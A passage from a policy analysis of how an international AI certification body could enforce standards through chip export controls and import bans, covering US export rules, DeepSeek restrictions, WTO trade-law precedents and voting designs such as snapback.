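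Companies could get more chips by qualifying as trusted data-centre operators, known as validated end users, which required meeting American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. A company from an allied country could then build data centres in countries in the middle group, but it could put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any single non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in Velland. A company based in Velland could have applied for a separate allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by 2027.

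The framework also restricted model weights. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country that wasn't an ally. Anyone could still publish weights, and published weights needed no licence. Going by what Kaplan disclosed about Anthropic's training runs, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below the threshold.

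A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States. The Biden White House wanted these governments to align their export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with its own. Technology security is the closest of the three to AI safety, but it mainly means preventing theft. A government could have met these terms without having any power to stop a dangerous training run.

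### Why it never took effect

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that the framework would cost them foreign sales. Microsoft argued that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. The European Commission complained because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group. A German company could buy as many chips as it liked for a data centre in Germany, but not for one in Poland.

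Exporters had 120 days to comply, and a year for some data-centre conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. The Trump administration stopped the framework on 13 May 2025, when the bureau told its enforcement officers not to apply the rules due to start on 15 May and promised a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The bureau argued that the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

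The complaint about second-tier status matters for certification because a certifying body would also have to tell friendly governments that they fell short. Switzerland and Poland had no published test to pass, so they could reasonably see their place in the middle group as a judgement on their friendship with the United States. A failed audit would have come with a list of faults to correct, which might have made the ranking easier to accept. The companies would still have lost sales and lobbied against it, and the new president had his own reasons to drop his predecessor's rule.

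### Deals with the Gulf states and China

At first, the administration negotiated with buyers one at a time. The week it dropped the framework, President Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting conditions.

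Each of these chips is about 3.5 times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them have the computing power of roughly 120,000 H100s. That is more than twice the ordinary cap the framework would have set for each country, although G42 and Humain might have received larger allowances as trusted operators.

Belfield had named both countries as large importers of chips with no effective regulation of frontier AI. Neither had to pass an AI safety law to get its approval. The conditions covered who could access the chips and where they might end up. Such a deal can suit the two governments that make it, but it gives a third government no standard to aim for. Velland could copy every law in the Emirates and still not get the same terms, because it has less money to invest in the United States and is less important to American diplomacy.

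Policy towards China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. In July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule allowed officials to consider applications case by case and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

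One argument for selling China older chips is that the sales might slow Huawei's growth. But the United States would struggle to persuade other exporters to refuse sales to uncertified countries while it took a share of the revenue from sales to a rival. The "no undercut" policy that Trager's group admired depends on suppliers trusting that the others won't sell.

### What did the November accord commit anyone to?

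Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries, launched in December 2025, that aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. In November 2026 some of its members, almost certainly ten, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's statement of 15 November lists nine countries besides the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). They are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also gives a total of ten. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, gives a total of nine and leaves out Singapore.

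Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign soon afterwards. With the Netherlands, the signatories would include the home countries of ASML and of all three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, but Taiwan would still be an obvious omission.

The declaration requires much less of its signatories than chip denial would. It sets up five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security, and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It has no common list of controlled goods and no binding limit on exports to China. It also covers more than AI, since the protected infrastructure includes ports and energy systems. Some EU governments worry that such broad terms could limit their freedom to make their own technology rules. China objects to the group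 altogether, and one example of its response is Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

Membership did not guarantee access to chips, either. One day after the State Department named Singapore as a signatory, the Commerce Department published a rule that treated the country as a likely route for chips to reach China.

### The rule of November 2026

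The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order on terminology. The rule has two main parts, one about customers who rent chips and the other about countries that import them.

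The first part closes a gap that the bureau had left open. In 2009, and again in 2014, the bureau took the position that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese company with chips that nobody could legally ship to China without a licence. The new rule leaves that position partly in place and controls the chips instead of the rental. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. More than 20 countries are embargoed, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and China matters most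 here.

A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a subsidiary in Singapore cannot rent the chips freely. Suppliers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, and it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

The licence requirement starts above a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s:

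12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Velland's data centre could rent out about 15% of its 5,000 chips, or 750, to Chinese companies before anyone needed a licence. At 40% of full speed, 750 chips would take 38 days to complete 10^24 operations and more than ten years to complete 10^26. A Chinese developer could rent 750 chips in each of 40 data centres and use them for smaller experiments or for serving customers. Training one large model across those sites would probably require a network that lets them share work as a unified whole, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres linked in this way count together.

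The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre later takes on Chinese customers and crosses the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The main threat is therefore denial of new chips, which will worry a growing cloud company more than one that plans to run its old chips until they wear out.

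The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American parent are exempt if the suppliers file regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American airlines gained a similar advantage when the United States downgraded Mexico's aviation regulator.

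The rule also requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres unless they can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence. That should make it harder to order chips through front companies, as Huawei did from TSMC.

Two bills would take parts of this further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would give the government explicit power to control remote access, instead of leaving officials to do it indirectly through the chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some means of checking their location. A law would also be harder than a rule for the next president to drop. A tough line has support in Congress, where John Moolenaar,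 who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### How the listed countries responded

The governments in South-East Asia were conciliatory. Singapore promised to study the rule and talk to affected companies, and said that it did not condone firms using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said that her country did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China and would examine data centres more closely. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, also reports that earlier in the year, at the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, the company under investigation for diverting chips, and found server racks with no chips in them.

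A Malaysian deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that the government would check AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). By 6 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was calling the restrictions quite worrying, though under control for now, and had asked two ministers to assess their impact (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

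This is some evidence that governments which import chips will act to protect their supply. The rule doesn't explain much of this yet, because Malaysia had announced checks with its customs officers on 13 November, three days before the rule came out, and the Indonesian raid had happened months earlier. Direct American pressure and the scandal over Megaspeed are better explanations.

Malaysia's experience also shows how such pressure can go wrong. In July 2025, soon after reports that the United States was considering chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export American AI chips. The United States wanted this kind of change, but sixteen months later Malaysia was on the list anyway. Its officials may have enforced the permits badly. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*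 (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five. Unlike Thailand's aviation regulator, which knew what it had to fix, Malaysia can't tell from the rule which failings to correct.

### How close is this to certification?

The American rules use the same penalty as the IAIO proposal, but they use it for a different purpose.

| | Diffusion Framework | November 2026 rule | IAIO |
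|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a country | Alliance with the United States | Risk that chips reach embargoed countries | AI safety laws and their enforcement |
| Who decides | American officials | American officials | An international body, after an audit |
| How a country improves its position | An agreement with the United States | Convincing American officials that the risk has fallen | Passing and enforcing the required laws |
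| Record so far | Withdrawn before compliance began | In force since 19 November 2026 | Not tried |

The part of the rule closest to certification deals with countries that "tolerate evasion". The Commerce Department will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This requires it to judge how well another government enforces rules, which is the hardest part of an IAIO audit. But those rules are America's own, so a country could pass without any AI safety law if it policed its ports and data centres well, or fail because of a few smugglers despite having an excellent AI regulator.

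It is unclear which American officials a worried government should try to convince. The Commerce Department can add countries to the five after consulting either the State Department or the president's national security adviser. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

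A listed country has no formal appeal. A company that fails to get a licence can appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but that procedure does not cover rulemaking. Malaysia and the others can, like anyone, submit comments until 19 January 2027, and otherwise have to rely on diplomacy. The IAIO proposal is vague about appeals, but its auditors would at least have to measure a country against a published standard.

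The rules have also changed too often to give a government much reason to plan around them. The framework lasted four months. The bureau then took eighteen months to remove it formally from the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts still applied. A licensing law takes years to draft, pass and staff, so a parliament that began work on one in January 2025 to get a larger allowance of chips would have lost the allowance long before the law was in force. The FAA's aviation ratings, by contrast, rest on ICAO's standards, so a government that starts reforms under one American president can still benefit from them under another.

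These rules show that denying chips to a whole country needs very little new law. If the United States joined an IAIO and Velland failed its audit, the Commerce Department could probably add Velland to the five countries within days and remove it when it passed. Denying cloud access would need another change, because the limits on renting apply only to companies from Macau and the embargoed countries. Getting American officials to tie their list to someone else's audit would be harder. They can now add a country because of smuggling, or leave one off because it is a valuable ally, and they would have to give up some of that freedom for a certificate to mean much.

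## Can AI products from uncertified countries be blocked, in practice and under trade law?

Members of an International AI Organization (IAIO) would also have to keep uncertified countries' AI out of their markets. That is harder than refusing to ship chips, because officials first have to recognise the AI. They can usually block a named company's app or hold a shipment of phones at a port. They have little chance of keeping out a model that anyone can download, or of proving which AI helped to design a car. World Trade Organization (WTO) law probably allows a carefully written ban, and even a member with a careless one might never face a binding ruling against it.

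### What could an inspector check?

Suppose companies in Velland, the imaginary uncertified country, want to sell four products in a member country.

| Product | What officials could check | How the seller could hide the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Paid AI service reached over the internet | Who runs the site and who receives the payments | Sell through a company in a certified country |
| Downloaded model | Whether the file matches a known model | Alter the model slightly and rename it |
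| Phone with a built-in model | The importer's papers and the software on a sample phone | Replace the model in a later update |
| Car designed with AI help | Design records and suppliers' declarations | Leave the AI out of the records |

The paid service never passes through customs, so a regulator has to work through companies it can reach. It can order internet providers to block the site, app stores to remove the app or card companies to refuse payments. Individuals can get round a blocked site with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. Resellers are a bigger problem. A company in a certified country could offer a chatbot under its own name and pass every question to a data centre in Velland. An auditor might uncover this from the company's bills, or by noticing that it has many customers but rents no chips.

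Downloaded models are harder to stop. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive and could be downloaded in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Software can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Inspectors could often tell that one model derives from another by comparing their weights, but a company that runs an altered model on its own servers can keep the weights private.

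A model can also have more than one origin. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), American security agencies accused the Chinese company DeepSeek and five others of extracting "billions of tokens" (fragments of text) from American models to do this. If a French company trained a model on a Velland model's answers, a customs officer would need a rule for deciding whether the new model was French, and the IAIO proposal doesn't supply one.

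Customs officers have the best chance of blocking AI that comes inside a phone, because the phone's maker needs an importer, warehouses and shops, which a government can inspect or fine. The United States already has a similar import ban. Its communications regulator announced in 2026 that it was barring new foreign-made humanoid robots, as ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) mentions. But it is easier to establish where a factory built a robot than where a developer trained the model inside it. A phone can also pass inspection with an approved model and download a different one later, so regulators would have to approve updates too.

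The finished car contains no trace of the AI that helped design it. Trager and colleagues point to "chain of custody" records, which let a buyer trace certified timber back through each company that handled it, and to new standards for marking the ownership of digital files. These work for companies that want to prove where something came from, but an engineer who used a Velland model for an afternoon could leave it out of the records.

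The United States has adopted a less ambitious restriction on cars. Starting with the 2027 model year, a January 2025 Commerce Department rule bars cars whose communication or self-driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, and it requires importers to declare that they comply. The rule covers software that runs in the car but not software used to design the car. Members of the ozone treaty made a similar choice when they dropped their planned ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

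A government could instead put the burden of proof on importers. Since 2022, American customs officers have presumed that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang were made with forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. Those officers know which region to look for, but an engineer anywhere can use a Velland model, so any shipment of cars might be suspect.

### Who has had to stop using DeepSeek?

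DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and governments began restricting it within weeks. The VPN company Surfshark counts at least nine countries that have banned or partly restricted it, of which only Italy and South Korea did so nationwide. The table draws on lists in Claims Journal and Insurance Journal (2026), and on The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans*.

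| Government | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | DeepSeek | Stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | Public employees and staff at key infrastructure | Stop using DeepSeek |
| Australia | Government bodies | Keep it off government devices |
| Czech Republic | Public administration | Stop using any DeepSeek service |

South Korea halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, but existing users could keep using it, and downloads resumed that April. In Germany, a data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Neither measure would stop someone from running a downloaded copy of the model at home.

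Most of the governments were worried about personal data and official secrets, because DeepSeek stores users' prompts on computers in China. They were not judging whether China regulated frontier AI well enough. Some of the rules would have applied to an American company too. Italy's data protection authority had briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

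The US Department of Homeland Security issued the most far-reaching order against hidden uses of DeepSeek. It told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had, including other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. The order was dated 24 July 2026 but became public only in October, so if the 60 days ran from July, they ended about four weeks before the order became public.

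Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that finding those other companies' products is the hard part. An agency may have bought an office assistant from an American company without knowing which model it uses. Contractors faced the same problem when the US government banned its own use of Anthropic's products. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft told them to list every place they used Claude, including inside software bought from others.

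National Law Review reported that an earlier order under the same law, against the software company Acronis, left contractors unsure what counted as "use", and advised them to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their own products. A contractor has good reason to check carefully, because it could lose a government contract if it gives a false answer. A shop that imports thousands of products has less at stake in each one and would probably accept whatever its suppliers declared.

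An IAIO ban would have to cover private customers too, and no government in the table has tried to stop private companies from using a downloaded Chinese model. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would also restrict AI by country, but only for federal agencies. Its list of countries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) is based on hostility to the United States, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang 2026) cites an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration have tried to bring in de facto bans on foreign open-source models. Such bans would be unpopular, according to the same report, because American companies increasingly use Chinese models, which cost less and are nearly as good.

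Some companies may drop AI models from uncertified countries without being told to. A company that sells to both the government and the public may find it simplest to use one approved model for everyone. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the federal order to influence which models software and cloud companies choose. Banks react to the FATF's grey list in much the same way.

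### Does a ban count as discrimination?

WTO law treats the four products differently. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers the phone and the car because they are goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers the paid service. A downloaded model could fall under either agreement, and governments have never settled which. Trager and colleagues accept that whether trade law covers AI at all is debatable, but they assume it does because WTO judges have applied old agreements to other new technologies.

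GATT, the WTO agreement on goods, requires a member to treat similar products from all WTO members equally, and to treat imports no worse than domestic products. It also generally forbids import bans. A country would probably break these rules if it admitted a French phone but turned away a nearly identical one from Velland because of where its model was trained. GATS, the agreement on services, also forbids favouring one foreign country over another, but its rules on market access and equal treatment with domestic companies apply only to the services that each country has agreed to open.

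A ban that breaks these rules can still be legal, because both agreements contain exceptions. A country can restrict trade when necessary to protect human life or health. It must not use the exception for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to disguise protection for its own industry. The country imposing the ban therefore has to show that the ban is necessary and applied fairly.

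### The necessity test

WTO judges decide whether a restriction is necessary by weighing four factors together. Trager and colleagues take this test from rulings on South Korean beef and American internet gambling. The table applies the test to two of Velland's products.

| Question | Paid service using a frontier model | Car designed with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the public interest at stake? | Very, if the model could help attackers | Equally, but the car itself poses no AI risk |
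| How much does the ban contribute to it? | A good deal, if users can't easily get round it | Little, except as pressure on Velland |
| How much trade does the ban restrict? | One kind of service | Potentially most manufactured goods |
| Is a less restrictive alternative reasonably available? | Perhaps testing the model itself | Testing the car, as regulators already do |

Trager and colleagues think the risks from AI are serious enough to satisfy the first question and justify quite severe restrictions. They say the answers on contribution and alternatives depend on how governments design the controls. But they conclude that the restrictions would probably pass "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI", because the controls would follow internationally agreed standards.

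That condition turns the practical problems into legal ones. If anyone can download the banned model, a ban on the paid version contributes much less to public safety. Velland could also argue that members should test its models and admit the ones that pass. Members could reasonably reply that passing a test doesn't show that a regulator will catch the next dangerous model, and that some tests need access to the developer's records. They would have no comparable reply if Velland made the same argument about the car. Trager and colleagues' argument is fairly convincing for services that run frontier models, but their rule on AI used in product development would probably fail.

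The beef case shows how hard it can be to rule out alternatives to a trade restriction. South Korea made shops choose between selling imported and domestic beef, to stop them from passing off cheap imports as Korean. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2000 that the restriction wasn't necessary, because South Korea could have used inspections and fines, as it did against similar fraud.

### When does an international standard help?

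Members could also rely on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules such as safety requirements for phones. It requires countries to base these rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a rule serves a legitimate aim such as safety and follows an international standard, judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complaining country has to prove otherwise. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could write the standards.

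They don't discuss which countries the IAIO would have to admit. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. The dolphin agreement admitted new countries by invitation, so its standard didn't qualify. An IAIO set up by a few major players could meet the same objection, particularly if it kept China out. It could start with a few members, but it would need to be open to all WTO members from the beginning.

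The agreement would also be less useful for some of the four products than for others. It doesn't cover services, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers production methods that leave no trace in the product, such as using AI to design a car.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

The closest legal precedent for jurisdictional certification is a US law on shrimp imports. Shrimp nets can drown sea turtles, and in 1989 Congress voted to bar shrimp from countries that the US government hadn't certified as protecting turtles adequately. The ban took effect in 1991 and applied worldwide from 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged it, arguing that the United States had no right to refuse ordinary shrimp because of how another country regulated its fishing boats.

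In 1998 the Appellate Body held that such a ban could be lawful, but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever their circumstances. They had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four that complained. A country that failed certification got no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. The ban also blocked shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they were caught in the waters of an uncertified country.

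The United States revised its guidelines to accept comparably effective programmes, and tried to negotiate a turtle agreement with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it. A ban on imports from uncertified countries can therefore survive a WTO challenge. However, the United States relied on the exception for conserving natural resources, which is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require a measure to be "necessary".

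The IAIO's published standards and audits would avoid several of the mistakes in the American law. But the IAIO proposal says little about appeals, and it could repeat the mistake about turtle-safe nets: a careful AI company in Velland would lose its foreign customers because its government had no regulator. Members could reduce the legal risk by letting the IAIO inspect and approve individual companies, but this would weaken the pressure on Velland's government, since its best exporters would no longer need it to reform.

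Exempting a friendly country would also be risky. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres could protect health, because old tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed. Brazil still lost, partly because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc. The mandatory enforcement rule would reduce this risk by making it harder for members to exempt an ally.

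### Could members claim national security?

GATT's security exception doesn't include the fairness conditions attached to its health exception. Trager and colleagues quote its central phrase, which protects any action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Taken alone, those words seem to let each government decide for itself what is necessary, and the United States has long argued that they do.

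The rest of the article limits this freedom. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or a government must take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel first interpreted these words in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

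The United States lost on the same words in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, citing excess production around the world. Panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye found that this excess production was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the findings and said that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions.

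By this standard, a missing licensing law in Velland would not be an emergency. IAIO members might have a case if a Velland model had just helped attackers shut down foreign hospitals, or if Velland were close to war with a member. But the IAIO would certify countries year after year under published rules, and a permanent system of regulation is difficult to present as a response to an emergency. Members would be safer relying on the health exception.

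The article also protects action a country takes under its UN Charter obligations to keep the peace. If the Security Council ordered sanctions on Velland, every WTO member would have a ready legal defence for cutting off trade. Without such an order, IAIO members would have to justify their own restrictions.

### Challenging a ban without a working appeals body

Velland might have a good case and still be unable to get a binding ruling. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the panel's report has no legal force while the appeal waits for someone to hear it. The United States did this with the steel and aluminium reports in January 2023.

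Velland's prospects would therefore depend on whom it challenged. The European Union, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. If Velland joined that arrangement, it could get a final decision against any of them. The United States has not joined, so it could keep a ruling for Velland from becoming final and leave its ban in place.

Even when the WTO's dispute system worked, it did little for Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country that challenged American restrictions on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States needed the restrictions to protect public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. The United States didn't open its market, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending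 up to $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property, a trivial sum for the United States. Velland would probably have as little leverage.

China wouldn't need to wait for a ruling before retaliating. After the American order against DeepSeek, China's commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" in response to substantive harm (Zhang 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The weak appeals system therefore makes it easier for large countries to impose a ban, but also makes a large target more likely to retaliate with measures of its own choosing.

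### The industry's objection

Technology companies have their own reasons to oppose import bans. *Rules of the Road* (2023), by CCIA, an American trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that AI is expensive and risky to develop, so companies need customers in many countries to recover their costs. It also argues that small companies are least able to follow different rules in each market, and that a country that blocks foreign AI harms its own businesses because the best product may be available only from abroad. CCIA adds that established companies often support restrictions to slow competitors.

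CCIA represents companies that profit from open markets, but the costs it describes are real. A carmaker selling in member countries would have to check every supplier's AI tools, and might keep separate design teams for member and non-member countries. CCIA also wants trade agreements to protect source code and algorithms from unwarranted disclosure, but inspectors might need to see them to trace a model.

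The IAIO would satisfy some of the association's other demands. CCIA prefers international standards to national ones and accepts exceptions where governments agree that a restriction is justified. If most large markets joined, a company could follow one set of minimum standards instead of dozens, though it would face a divided market if only half of them joined. Members could meet much of the objection by limiting the ban to services and devices that run frontier models and leaving out products merely designed with AI. They would lose little by this, since customs officers could hardly enforce a ban on products designed with AI.

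## Could the scheme restrain the countries that hold the veto?

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under the certification scheme they could not veto a chip denial, but powerful countries would still have other ways to stop one. France and the United Kingdom buy their advanced chips abroad, so a denial would hurt them. Russia already gets almost none, so it would lose little. China has its own chip industry and can retaliate, and no group of countries is likely to deny chips to the United States.

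### Where one country can still block a penalty

A few countries could found an International AI Organization (IAIO) without American permission, but they would have little to withhold from uncertified countries. American export law applies to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as that remains American policy, the IAIO probably can't start with enough power to matter.

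If the United States did join, its licensing officials would still decide who got the chips. Under the basic version of the scheme, they could keep supplying an ally that had failed its audit. Under the mandatory enforcement rule, the United States would risk losing its own certificate if they did so. That threat only works if the other members are willing to decertify their main supplier.

A large market can also block a penalty by continuing to buy from the penalized country. If the European Union kept admitting AI services from an uncertified country, that country's companies would lose much less business. Other members would then have less reason to enforce, and some might leave.

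A country needs an audit to be certified under the IAIO, so refusing one brings on the penalty. When a country keeps out IAEA inspectors, by contrast, other governments have to agree on what the refusal means and what to do about it. The IAIO's approach is a real improvement on a Security Council referral, where doing nothing favours the accused, but it doesn't help much against a country that can manage without the certificate.

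### Consensus, weighted votes and reserved seats

Suppose the IAIO has a board of 20 countries, including the United States and China. Under weighted voting, the invented vote shares are 40% for the United States, 20% for China, and 40% for the other 18 countries combined. Withdrawing a certificate takes two-thirds of the votes, unless the board decides by consensus.

| Voting rule | Could the United States block alone? | Could China block alone? | Smallest group that could block |
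|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | Yes | Any one member |
| Weighted votes | Yes, because the others have only 60% | No, because the others have 80% | The United States |
| Reserved seats, one vote each | No | No | Any seven members |

Weighted voting can recreate the veto for one country. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone.

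Reserved seats give the leading countries a permanent voice but no veto. The IAEA's board, which reserves seats for countries with advanced nuclear industries, decides most questions by simple majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding, and either could have vetoed a similar decision in the Security Council.

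Another model is the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for certified timber. Trager and colleagues describe its assembly, which divides members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An IAIO could give a third of its votes each to frontier countries, other countries, and a group of technical experts and civil society. If only the United States and China sat in the frontier chamber, each would have a sixth of all votes, too few to block a two-thirds decision alone. But if every decision also needed a majority within each chamber, either country could block it by voting against it, because a one-to-one split in the frontier chamber is not a majority.

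A government that now holds a veto at the UN may be least willing to accept the fairest of these rules, under which it would give an organisation power over its AI industry in return for one vote in twenty. Barring an accused country from voting would stop it from protecting itself but not from protecting an ally, and could make such a government even less willing to join.

### How sanctions on Iran returned without a vote

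The board's choice of voting rule matters less if deadlock leads to a penalty. The Security Council has tried this once. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. To stop Russia or China vetoing their return if Iran cheated, resolution 2231 set up a procedure known as snapback:

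1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that *keeps* the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passes no such resolution, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, but that would only bring the sanctions back.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also won four votes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They included an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, and asset freezes.

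Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its process for settling disputes, so their notification had no legal effect. In October they joined Iran in telling the UN that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that the sanctions had no legal basis. They also resisted reviving the committee and expert panel that had overseen the sanctions. The procedure for restoring sanctions prevented a veto, but it couldn't make Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, enforce them.

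An IAIO could borrow the idea by making certificates expire. If a certificate lasted three years and renewal needed consensus, a country's friends could no longer protect it by blocking a decision, but its enemies could block the renewal even if the country had passed every audit.

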